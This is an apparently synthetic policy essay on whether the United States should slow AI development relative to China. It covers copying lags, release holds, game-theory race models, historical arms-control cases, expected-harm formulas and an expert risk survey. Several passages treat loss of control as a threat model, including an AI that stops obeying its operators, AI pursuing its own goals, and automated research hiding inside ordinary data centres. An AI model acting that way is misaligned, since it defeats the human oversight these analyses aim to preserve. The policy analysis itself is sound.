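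China would gain far more from a complete stop. If American models did not improve at all, Chinese companies would reach today's American level in about six and a half months at their present pace, or in about 13 months if they could not copy American models. The shorter time is more likely, because most of the models they would copy are already on sale. After that, China would be ahead. People who say that a slowdown hands China the lead are describing a complete stop, and they are right about that case.

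The formula doesn't cover the cap on automated research. Nobody has measured how much of the American lead comes from AI systems doing research, so an official would have to estimate separately how much the cap would reduce that lead.

### What a release hold would cost

A six-month hold doesn't reduce American computing power, and it keeps new models from the followers who would copy them. The resulting delay to Chinese companies' own models could range from nothing to six months, the upper end being the case where everything they copy reaches them six months late.

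| Rule | Assumption about copying | American lead in finished models | American lead in models on public sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | It recovers 6.5 months, as now | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| American computing power halved | It still recovers 6.5 months | 3.25 months | 3.25 months |
| American computing power halved | It recovers half of the lead | 4.9 months | 4.9 months |
| Six-month release hold | China doesn't need the newest American models | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |
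| Six-month release hold | Everything copied arrives six months late | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |

The table uses IFP's figures and leaves out the two months that American companies may already hold models back. The release hold could nearly erase the American lead in products on sale without shrinking the lead in finished models. According to ChinaTalk, release delays would probably preserve the lead in finished models and might widen it. That seems right as long as American companies keep improving their models in private, which the hold allows.

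Delaying a model's release by six months would not stop rivals from learning from it in other ways. A spy could still steal the weights before release, and engineers could still take ideas to a new employer. The delay would also give thieves six more months in which the stolen model was better than anything they could buy.

Lost sales are a more serious objection, since revenue pays for chips. ChinaTalk expects American companies to suffer but doubts that Chinese companies would get all the lost revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. But if Chinese products were within two weeks of the best American ones on sale, more customers would have a reason to switch.

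### What would break the arithmetic

The calculations assume that Chinese computing power stays far behind. Doubling China's chip supply would reduce the American advantage as much as halving the American supply would. If both happened, the advantage would fall to fourfold, and the lead from computing power would fall to 6.5 months.

The AI Futures Project thinks that China cannot make enough of its own chips to make a significant difference by 2027. Its best domestic manufacturer is still well behind, and only one company, in the Netherlands, has managed to make the most advanced chip-printing machines. If China did get the chips, TIME suggests that its plentiful energy could become a critical advantage. Limited capital might still hold it back. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that this constrains Chinese developers, as do export controls.

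A Chinese breakthrough in AI methods could also make the estimate wrong. DeepSeek has found ways to run models more efficiently. But such discoveries usually reach American companies too. Epoch's Anson Ho also argues that companies with few chips have no special advantage in making them, because better-equipped competitors can run more experiments. The danger would be a large improvement that a Chinese company kept secret. American companies might also become less inventive. The Next Web (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, with most of the fall in the last year.

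Recursive self-improvement would undermine these estimates the most, because a lead in months measures time, not ability. If AI doubled the speed of American progress, a lag of six and a half months would cover as much progress as 13 months does now. IFP's conversion of computing power into months relies on past growth, so it would no longer apply. The leader's advantage might then grow faster than anyone could copy it, and a rule that delayed the leader by three months at the wrong moment could set the leader back far more than the table suggests. As of September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had found the feedback too weak to sustain itself. The estimates therefore have some use for now, but an official should not rely on them for a rule that lasts several years.

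### Three assumptions behind deregulating for security

The calculations so far concern the drawbacks of adding a rule, while *Mutually Assured Deregulation* considers removing rules to make a country safer. Abiri rejects three assumptions that he says must all hold for this policy to make sense: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies enough to matter, and that the security gained by arriving first outweighs the new dangers.

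Abiri calls the first the durable lead assumption. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of rival chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. During 2024 the gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 points to 0.3. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, open publication and researchers moving between companies and countries.

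His data show that Chinese models improved quickly, but the data make the two countries look closer than they were, because scores have to converge when the best models get nearly everything right on a test. Later evidence is less favourable to him. Tom's Hardware reports that in November 2026 the leading American model scored 65 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 47 for the leading Chinese one.

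"Durable" can also describe either a country's overall lead or its exclusive hold on a particular ability. The United States has stayed ahead since 2023, but its exclusive hold on any particular ability has lasted only about seven months. Abiri is right that a country cannot secure a lasting advantage with one burst of development and regulate later. But his evidence doesn't show that staying ahead is impossible, or that a country could stay ahead without continued effort.

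Deregulators' second assumption, confusingly named "low drag", is that existing rules cause a lot of drag. Abiri's evidence against it comes largely from environmental regulation. In 1995 Porter and van der Linde argued that good rules can prompt companies to find improvements that repay some or all of the cost of complying. In 2017 Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed the research and concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. Abiri adds that AI companies report smoother development under well-designed governance.

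This evidence applies well to some AI rules. A carmaker can meet an emissions standard with a better engine and sell as many cars as before. Similarly, a company that has to test its models may catch a fault that would have cost it more later. If most AI rules work this way, removing them would speed up development only a little.

The carmaker comparison works less well for a development limit, which slows companies on purpose. Such a limit would reward more efficient methods, as the chip shortage has in China, and these might offset some of the slowdown. But the methods would also spread to Chinese companies, so they would do little to restore the lead. The release hold falls somewhere between the two kinds of rule, because it delays a company's income without stopping its research.

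Abiri's third assumption is that the benefits of arriving first exceed the dangers of arriving carelessly. He expects lightly governed AI to bring more hacking and disinformation in the near term, then wider access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. The incidents of 2026 support him on hacking and disinformation, and give some warning about loss of control. Comparing the benefits with these dangers also requires an estimate of what a country could do with a lead.

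### What a lead allows a country to do

American politicians often assume that the country leading in AI will lead in everything else. Arbel and Tokson quote Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, warning that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind "everywhere: economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, cited the AI race as a reason not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations".

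Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what the lead is supposed to be in. China might have AI in more factories while the United States has the best model at mathematics. He agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the step from a Chinese lead in AI to Chinese military domination "more asserted than demonstrated". His questions amount to a series of conditions for a better model to become military power:

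1. The model is better at something an armed force needs, such as finding flaws in enemy software.
2. It works reliably outside tests.
3. The armed force can use it at scale, which for drones takes minerals, factories, supply lines and trained units.
4. The other side cannot counter it.
5. The advantage lasts long enough to use.

A lead of seven months makes the last condition hard to meet for anything that needs a factory. If a country took two years to build a drone fleet around a new model, its rival would have an equally good model long before the fleet was ready. Software doesn't have to be manufactured, so a government with a much better hacking model could use it within days against power stations or weapons systems that the other side had not yet patched. Losing a lead is therefore most dangerous in hacking, and officials should look at hacking scores before general ones.

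China may also gain military power without ever having the best AI models. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese plan to stay one or two years behind the United States in AI but put its weaker models into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) likewise emphasises wide adoption and rapid improvement over any single breakthrough. American rules on frontier models would not cause this danger, and repealing them would do little to prevent it.

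Fast-following has a military side. The Jamestown Foundation finds that researchers linked to the Chinese army and defence industry did much of the published Chinese work on distilling models without detection. An American model released quickly may therefore help the Chinese military, which the American lead is meant to deter.

The main argument for guarding even a small lead is that recursive self-improvement might make it permanent, a possibility that even Arbel and Tokson accept. If it did, a country that reached that stage seven months late could not catch up by adding computing power later. Anthropic expects transformative AI systems by 2028. If that is right, a rule adopted now could take effect during the months when the lead matters most. Amodei fears that China would then be able to dominate democracies militarily, even if its systems stayed under control.

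A lost lead may also be hard to regain for more ordinary reasons. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and that China is already ahead there. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Customers and programmers who have built products around one model have a reason to stay with it. And if a Chinese company took the lead, it might stop publishing its weights, so American companies could not count on following as cheaply as Chinese ones do now.

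These arguments count against some rules much more than others. A limit on how companies use their chips is fairly easy to reverse because the companies still have the chips when it ends, but if a limit leads companies to cancel new data centres, the effects could take years to undo. Leavy's point about open-weight models applies to rules on publication and has less force against a cap on training. The self-improvement argument is strong against a long limit on development but weak against a hold on releases that lets internal research continue.

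Bauschard points out that if AI became powerful enough to make factories, alliances and energy irrelevant, it isn't obvious that the winning government would still control it. A very large lead could also provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late.

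Nobody has settled how large a lead a country needs before it can slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead first how big it should be, and none had a clear answer. Qian concludes that their implicit answer is "the larger, the better". On that view, no lead is ever large enough to justify slowing down, and widening it doesn't make a slowdown more acceptable.

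An official could avoid this by setting a minimum American lead, such as three months. On IFP's figures, halving American computing power would keep the lead above three months under either assumption about copying, though under one of them by only a week. Cutting it to a quarter would maintain the minimum only if copying recovered half of the lead, and would otherwise leave no lead. Freezing American computing power at today's level would have the same result once Chinese computing power had doubled twice, and a third doubling would bring the lead below three months under either assumption. The release hold would maintain the minimum lead in finished models, but perhaps not in models on public sale, so the official would also have to decide which lead the country needs.

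## Predicting whether rivals will match restraint

The estimates of what China would gain from an American slowdown assumed that Chinese companies would keep their usual pace. China might also slow down, or it might speed up to take advantage. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can help an official who has some idea of what Chinese leaders want and fear predict which it will do.

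### Two countries that can slow or race

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), starts with two equally matched countries. To illustrate its assumptions, suppose a country that wins the race with an AI it can control gains 10 points, and its rival loses 10. If the winner loses control of its AI, both countries lose 90. If neither races, both stay at zero. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the possible gain and loss cancel out and only the danger of losing control remains.

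A country that races alone can then expect 10 × (1 − *p*) − 90 × *p* points, where *p* is the chance that the winner loses control. The table gives the results for two values of *p*, with country A's points first and country B's second.

| | B slows, 5% risk | B races, 5% risk | B slows, 20% risk | B races, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slows | 0, 0 | −14, 5 | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

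At a risk of 5 per cent, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B slows, A gets 5 by racing instead of 0 by slowing. If B races, A loses 4.5 by racing instead of 14 by slowing. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and lose 4.5, although both would have got 0 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

At 20 per cent, A would rather slow down if B does, because it would now lose 10 points by racing alone. But if B races, A would still rather race and lose 18 than slow down and lose 26. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together and must settle for a hare if they can't rely on each other. A treaty is much easier to keep in a stag hunt because neither side wants to cheat if it trusts the other to comply.

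With these payoffs, the change comes at a risk of 10 per cent. If winning is worth *W* and losing control costs *D*, it comes at

*p* = *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If losing control is only as bad as winning is good, the risk of losing control has to reach 50 per cent before it deters a rival. The essay quotes a commentator, Hunter Ash, who thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash and the essay's author weigh catastrophe against victory differently, so they could agree on how likely a catastrophe is and still disagree about whether the risk would deter rivals.

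Even in a stag hunt, a country needs some confidence in its rival before it slows down. With the same payoffs, if the risk of losing control is 11 per cent, it needs to think the rival is at least 90 per cent likely to slow down too. The threshold falls to 44 per cent at a risk of 20 per cent, and to 26 per cent at a risk of 30 per cent.

Whether rivals will match restraint depends on how high each government believes the risk is, and one unworried government is enough to make both race. If Washington put the risk at 20 per cent and Beijing put it at 5, China would race regardless, and an American government that knew this would do better to race too.

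A government may also not want a mutual slowdown. If the loser of the race lost only 5 points and the risk of losing control were 1 per cent, each country would expect to gain about 1.6 points if both raced and nothing if both held back. A country that expected to win would have even more reason to race. President Trump's public position, that the United States is ahead and that the alarm is a hoax, fits this case better than it fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides wish they could stop.

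### The effect of a lead

The two countries in the table are equally advanced, but the United States is some months ahead of China. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for a lead. They compare a complete pause with a race that carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and they measure the harm of catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

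When the countries are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, the formulas predict a race if the harm from a catastrophe is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each country pauses if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

Now suppose one country has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both behave alike. The leader will pause, even if its rival races, once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.4. The trailing country won't join the pause until the loss exceeds about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower uses the pause to overtake it. A bigger American lead could therefore make Washington more willing to slow down and Beijing less willing to match it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to build up the lead first and negotiate afterwards.

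In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who fell behind in a simplified race chose unsafe development more often. They also responded to their opponent's last move, so one player's caution could encourage the other to be cautious. Because the participants were volunteers playing a game, the result is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size in governments.

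Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, which would move countries towards a pause. Most of their evidence comes from American polls, statements by researchers and Western institutions, although China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. Some of the team work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. They also leave out the option that Amodei and most regulators have in mind, which is to keep developing AI more slowly.

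*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar result. In its model, countries speed up when they value being first more than they fear the risks of haste. When the fear is greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding shared risks that accumulate could make cooperation possible. These models all assume that haste creates a danger and that the danger falls on both sides, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears and gives no reason for cooperation to a reader who doubts either assumption.

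A rival's choice still depends partly on one's own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. An official who assumes China will race regardless may overlook how much American policy contributes to that.

### How carefully competitors race

Countries and companies that race can still choose how many precautions to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice for any number of competing teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

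A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, hostility is 1, and the leading team is 0.6 ahead of the next. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. That would give the second team nearly a 20 per cent chance of success instead of a defeat that it considers as bad as disaster. The leader can prevent this by going no higher than 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the safety level the leader can afford is

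leader's safety = lead ÷ hostility, up to a maximum of 1

If hostility fell to 0.5, the same lead would be enough for complete safety. This puts Amodei's argument that a lead gives time for caution into mathematical form, and adds that the same lead allows less caution when the competitors are more hostile to each other.

The table gives the chance of disaster when *µ* is 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues and averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

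| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Every case in the table is more dangerous with five teams than with two, because each team is less likely to win without cutting corners. The race is also more dangerous when teams know where they stand. Teams that know they are almost level have the strongest reason to take risks, whereas a team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether a risk would make any difference.

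However, extra teams reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for much more than recklessness, because only weak teams act recklessly and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. When hostility is low and skill counts for little, making every team's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information means knowing who is ahead. A government needs a different kind of information to tell whether its rival is keeping a promise, and the teams in the model cannot make promises. The model therefore does not show that governments should withhold information from each other, and Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

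The earlier model also treats the race as a single event, so no team can fall behind, learn and overtake. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) allows for that by letting each side decide in each period whether to use the technology now or wait until it understands it better. Abraham and colleagues also object that the earlier model doesn't explain why countries invest in the race. It leaves out misuse as well, since an AI that works as intended counts as a success even if its owner intends something terrible.

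The ratio of lead to hostility is the useful part for judging the development limit. The limit gives up some of the American lead for safety. A modest limit may leave China with no reason to gamble, but one that slowed the United States by more than its lead would give China a reason to cut its own precautions to pull ahead.

### When regulating a race does harm

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) argue in *To regulate or not* that making racers more careful is not an improvement in itself. In their model, developers who ignore safety work *s* times as fast as careful ones, but have a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out their winnings. Developers copy whichever behaviour has earned the most.

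In a short race for a large final prize, two careful developers each get half the prize on average. If both are reckless, they finish *s* times as fast but lose their winnings with probability *p*. As a group, they are better off reckless if *s*(1 − *p*) is more than 1, so *p* must be below 1 − 1/*s*. But a single reckless developer beats a careful one to the whole prize, so recklessness spreads even above that limit, as long as *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*). If reckless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two limits are 33 and 78 per cent.

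| Chance of a setback | What developers do unregulated | What is best for them as a group | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Ignore safety | Ignore safety | Harmful: everyone gets the benefits later |
| 33% to 78% | Ignore safety | Take precautions | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Take precautions | Take precautions | Little |

In a long race, where steady income matters more than the final prize, careful developers usually prevail without help. But over a range of moderate risks, developers are more careful than is good for them as a group, and closer monitoring makes this worse. Adding competitors widens the middle range of risk in both kinds of race.

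These results are a fair reason to be wary of a rule for low-risk AI products, but they can't justify accepting a 30 per cent chance of losing control of a frontier model. In this model, developers who suffer a setback lose their winnings. Han and colleagues also tried spreading the loss among all the competitors, and the findings for the short race held. But they measure welfare by what the competitors receive. If a failure would also kill people outside the race, the risk at which speed stops being worthwhile is far lower than 33 per cent.

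The developers in their model also copy one another within a population of 100, which resembles a market of companies more than a contest between two governments. The model does not cover a rule that binds only the American half of the market.

### Why the case for racing undermines itself

Many people who want the United States to race believe that the first country with superintelligence will dominate the others. For the sake of argument, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this and assumes that governments are well informed and care most about survival. It then derives three dangers from these assumptions.

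A project to build superintelligence could lead to war. Superintelligence could give one country lasting dominance only if it neutralized its rivals' nuclear weapons, since they could otherwise threaten to retaliate. A nuclear-armed government that expected this would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. It might hold back if it could steal the results and keep pace, but then the country that ran the project would not gain dominance.

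They argue that the speed needed to achieve dominance also raises the risk of losing control. If AI improved gradually, other countries would keep up, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap, which also leaves engineers the least time to adapt their methods of control. And a system that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could presumably also defeat the American ones if it stopped obeying.

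Winning the race safely would still create a danger at home. Whoever directed the AI system, whether a company, an official or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners. A fast, secret race would leave little time to build checks on that power, so the winning country might lose the democracy it was trying to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 per cent likely to do the same. The threshold is low because they made racing so much worse than mutual restraint, and it would be higher with a milder difference.

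In their example, whether the United States should build superintelligence depends on how much it trusts China not to. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government that considered losing control and a Chinese superintelligence equally fatal would build.

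The argument works best against people who say that whoever wins AI wins everything. It is much weaker against someone who wants better drones, stronger companies and a lead of a few months, because that person never assumed a sudden leap. Katzke and Futerman accept this. They propose arms control only for superintelligence, and think it is unlikely to succeed for AI in general because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart.

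### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own programme. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s, did much of the work and came to employ tens of thousands of people. Soviet scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

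The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969, so the Soviet armed forces gained an arsenal that their main rival lacked. They appear to have achieved nothing with it. They could not have used it against the United States without risking nuclear retaliation, and the people known to have died at Sverdlovsk were Soviet citizens. The United States gave up little, because it already had nuclear weapons and the Nixon administration saw limited military value in biological ones.

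American restraint may not have caused the expansion either. Soviet work on biological weapons was decades old by 1972, and some of the people in charge believed the Americans were secretly continuing theirs. The convention did not provide for routine inspections, which could have exposed Soviet cheating or reassured Soviet officials about the United States.

As in this case, a government could hide forbidden AI work inside permitted work. A laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow plague, and a data centre that trains a customer-service model can train one for hacking. But the largest training runs need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, so they are harder to conceal than a few fermenters. This makes it easier to detect breaches of the development limit's cap on computing power. Breaches of its cap on automated research are more like the biological case, since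 an AI system can run small experiments in a data centre that looks like any other.

The greatest difference is how much a country loses through restraint. The United States lost little by giving up weapons it hardly needed, and it didn't wait for anyone else to act. Giving up progress in AI would mean losing medicines, revenue and military tools, so an American government would care far more about whether China was cheating.

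### American limits on exporting encryption

For much of the 1990s, American companies needed special permission to export strong encryption, software that scrambles messages so outsiders can't read them. They could usually sell foreigners only a version with a 40-bit key, which has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected this way in eight days, using machines at his institution.

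The rule didn't stop foreigners from getting strong encryption. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a strong program, PGP, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. In a 1999 survey, Lance Hoffman's team at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, although many were weak too. The government lifted most of the limits in 2000.

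Foreign software companies gained customers who wanted what American companies weren't allowed to sell. American intelligence agencies probably gained some years in which ordinary foreign messages were easier to read, though outsiders can't measure how much this was worth. A terrorist who took the trouble could use PGP. In 2015, 15 years after the rule lapsed, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-strength keys, because programmers had never removed them. This left people, including Americans, exposed to criminals.

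Open-weight models are comparable to encryption software because neither can be recalled once published. The comparison is weak for building a frontier model, which requires scarce chips, whereas a competent programmer abroad could write strong encryption from published mathematics on an ordinary computer.

The case also supports the worry that restrictions hurt defenders. The export limits weakened a tool that mainly protects people, as an AI access rule would if it shut out hospitals. The release hold is less likely to cause that kind of lasting damage, because companies would sell the full model after six months and would not have to maintain a weaker version for foreigners.

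Neither case is a good test of whether a shared danger leads rivals to hold back. Exporting strong encryption posed no risk of catastrophe to the exporting country. Soviet smallpox is a closer test because an epidemic could have spread back to Soviet cities, and the government developed the weapon anyway. This is reason to doubt that governments always respond to such dangers as the stag hunt suggests. But smallpox infects people only if someone releases it, deliberately or accidentally, while the fear about AI is that building the system could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

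### Beijing's response in September 2026

China responded to Amodei's 12 September 2026 proposal for pacing two days later, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI and called on all parties to work together. Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) also quotes an editorial in the state-run *Global Times* that called Amodei's essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector".

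China was rejecting a plan thatLinked a slowdown to measures that would keep it behind, so its response was not simply a refusal to slow down. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. China would have had to cooperate on safety under those restrictions. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like from Beijing's point of view if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

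The response reveals little about what China would do if the United States offered equal limits. Chinese leaders have shown some signs of concern. The head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions a recent speech in which Xi Jinping raised the risk of losing control, but is unsure how to interpret it. Such statements may be sincere, or officials may want a larger say in international rules.

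According to Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, China regulates AI at home through its cybersecurity law, which covers public content and the safety of systems, but it refuses outside limits on development and supports faster growth at companies such as Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. The same report says the state security minister's worries include political security and ideological stability as well as critical infrastructure, so a Chinese official who talks about AI "safety" may be referring to the political content of a chatbot's answers.

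China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, show the same pattern. Companies whose public services could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. In the terms used for the two sample rules, China already controls release and leaves development largely unrestricted.

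The release hold is therefore the easier rule for China to match. Chinese officials already examine models before launch, and tests for hacking or biological weapons could be added to that process. A six-month wait would be a much bigger step, because Chinese companies compete by releasing models quickly and publishing the weights. An official could expect China to adopt some of the same tests for its own reasons, but shouldn't count on it to delay releases.

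China would probably not match the development limit while American chip controls stayed in place. It is behind, which makes restraint less attractive in both the model of Roussel and colleagues and the race experiment. It has also publicly described a slowdown combined with chip controls as containment. And Trump's insistence on staying ahead gives Chinese officials little reason to expect the United States to restrain itself for long.

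That prediction could change if China came to fear losing control of AI more, if the United States offered limits that applied equally to both countries, or if each could check on the other. In the meantime, an official who wanted to limit AI development would have to choose a limit that kept the United States ahead even if China carried on as before.

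## Comparing the risks of a stricter and a laxer rule

China would probably not match an American limit on AI development, so an official considering one has to decide whether more safety at home is worth the ground lost abroad. One way to decide is to compare expected harms. The expected harm of an outcome is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be. A government should adopt the stricter of two rules if it removes more expected harm than it adds:

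*c* × *C* + *m* × *M* > *r* × *R* + *B*

- *c* is the fall in the probability of a catastrophic loss of control.
- *m* is the fall in the probability of catastrophic misuse.
- *r* is the rise in the probability that a rival state comes to dominate the regulating country.
- *C*, *M* and *R* are how bad those three outcomes would be, all in the same unit.
- *B* is the value, in that unit, of the benefits people lose because AI improves more slowly or reaches them later.

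The probabilities must cover the same period, such as the next five years. Any of the changes can be negative. If a rule left hospitals without good defensive tools and so made catastrophic misuse more likely, *m* would be negative and count against the rule.

The formula uses only changes in probability, so cutting the risk of losing control from 50 to 49 per cent is worth as much as cutting it from 5 to 4 per cent. Someone who is terrified of AI therefore has no more reason to support a particular rule than someone who is mildly worried, unless they expect the rule to reduce the risk by more percentage points.

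### A worked example

These figures are illustrative and do not estimate the effect of either sample rule.

| | Laxer rule | Stricter rule | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 5% | 4% | −1.0 |
| Misuse | 3% | 2.8% | −0.2 |
| Rival dominance | 2% | 2.5% | +0.5 |

Suppose that losing control and misuse would be equally bad (*M* = *C*), and set lost benefits aside. The stricter rule is then better if

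1.0 × *C* + 0.2 × *C* > 0.5 × *R*, so *R* < 2.4 × *C*

It is worth adopting unless a rival's dominance would be more than 2.4 times as bad as losing control of AI.

But a rival that overtakes might lose control of its own systems, which could harm people everywhere. If the stricter rule adds 0.4 points to that risk, it lowers the total risk of losing control by only 0.6 points:

0.6 × *C* + 0.2 × *C* > 0.5 × *R*, so *R* < 1.6 × *C*

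An official has to treat a rival's triumph and a rival's accident as separate outcomes of being overtaken. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a country can gain a decisive advantage only if someone remains in control of the leading systems. Counting the same future as both outcomes would exaggerate the case against the stricter rule.

The next table gives the value at which each input would reverse the answer if the others stayed the same. It uses the simpler version of the example, with no added risk abroad, as the starting point.

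| Input, in percentage points | Value in the example | Reverses the answer if rival dominance is half as bad as losing control | If equally bad | If twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss of control at home | 1.0 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.3 | Below 0.8 |
| Change in misuse | Falls by 0.2 | Rises by more than 0.75 | Rises by more than 0.5 | Rises at all |
| Rise in rival dominance | 0.5 | Above 2.4 | Above 1.2 | Above 0.6 |
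| Added loss of control abroad | 0 | Above 0.95 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.2 |

Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad would still be right to adopt the rule even if they had underestimated the rise in rival dominance by half. For someone who thinks dominance is twice as bad, an error of just over a fifth in either main estimate would reverse the answer, and nobody can estimate these risks that precisely.

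Lost benefits can also reverse this conclusion. If losing control and rival dominance would each do $10 trillion of damage, the rule reduces expected damage by a net 0.7 per cent of $10 trillion, or $70 billion. It would not be worth adopting if delayed medicines, lost income and other losses cost people more than that.

Some opponents of regulation would reject the whole comparison. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes their doctrine as the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from early oversight. In the formula, this means *R* is so large that no such reduction could outweigh the harm of slowing down. If the example's rule raised the risk of rival dominance by only 0.01 points, anyone who still opposed it for this reason would have to think dominance more than 120 times as bad as losing control.

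Different parts of the formula matter for the two sample rules. For the release hold, *r* is probably small because companies would keep improving their models privately, and *c* is small because the hold doesn't restrict internal use. The decision is mostly whether some protection against novices and the discovery of any faults in testing justify delaying the benefits by six months. The development limit has a larger effect on both *c* and *r*, so the decision about it depends heavily on how bad a rival's dominance would be.

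### A survey of 272 experts

An official who needs probabilities may turn to surveys of experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

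The survey covered 24 risks, and participants estimated probabilities only for those they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. "Severe" harm included up to a million deaths. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

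Participants did this for two futures. In the first, business as usual, organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce those risks.

| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
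| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

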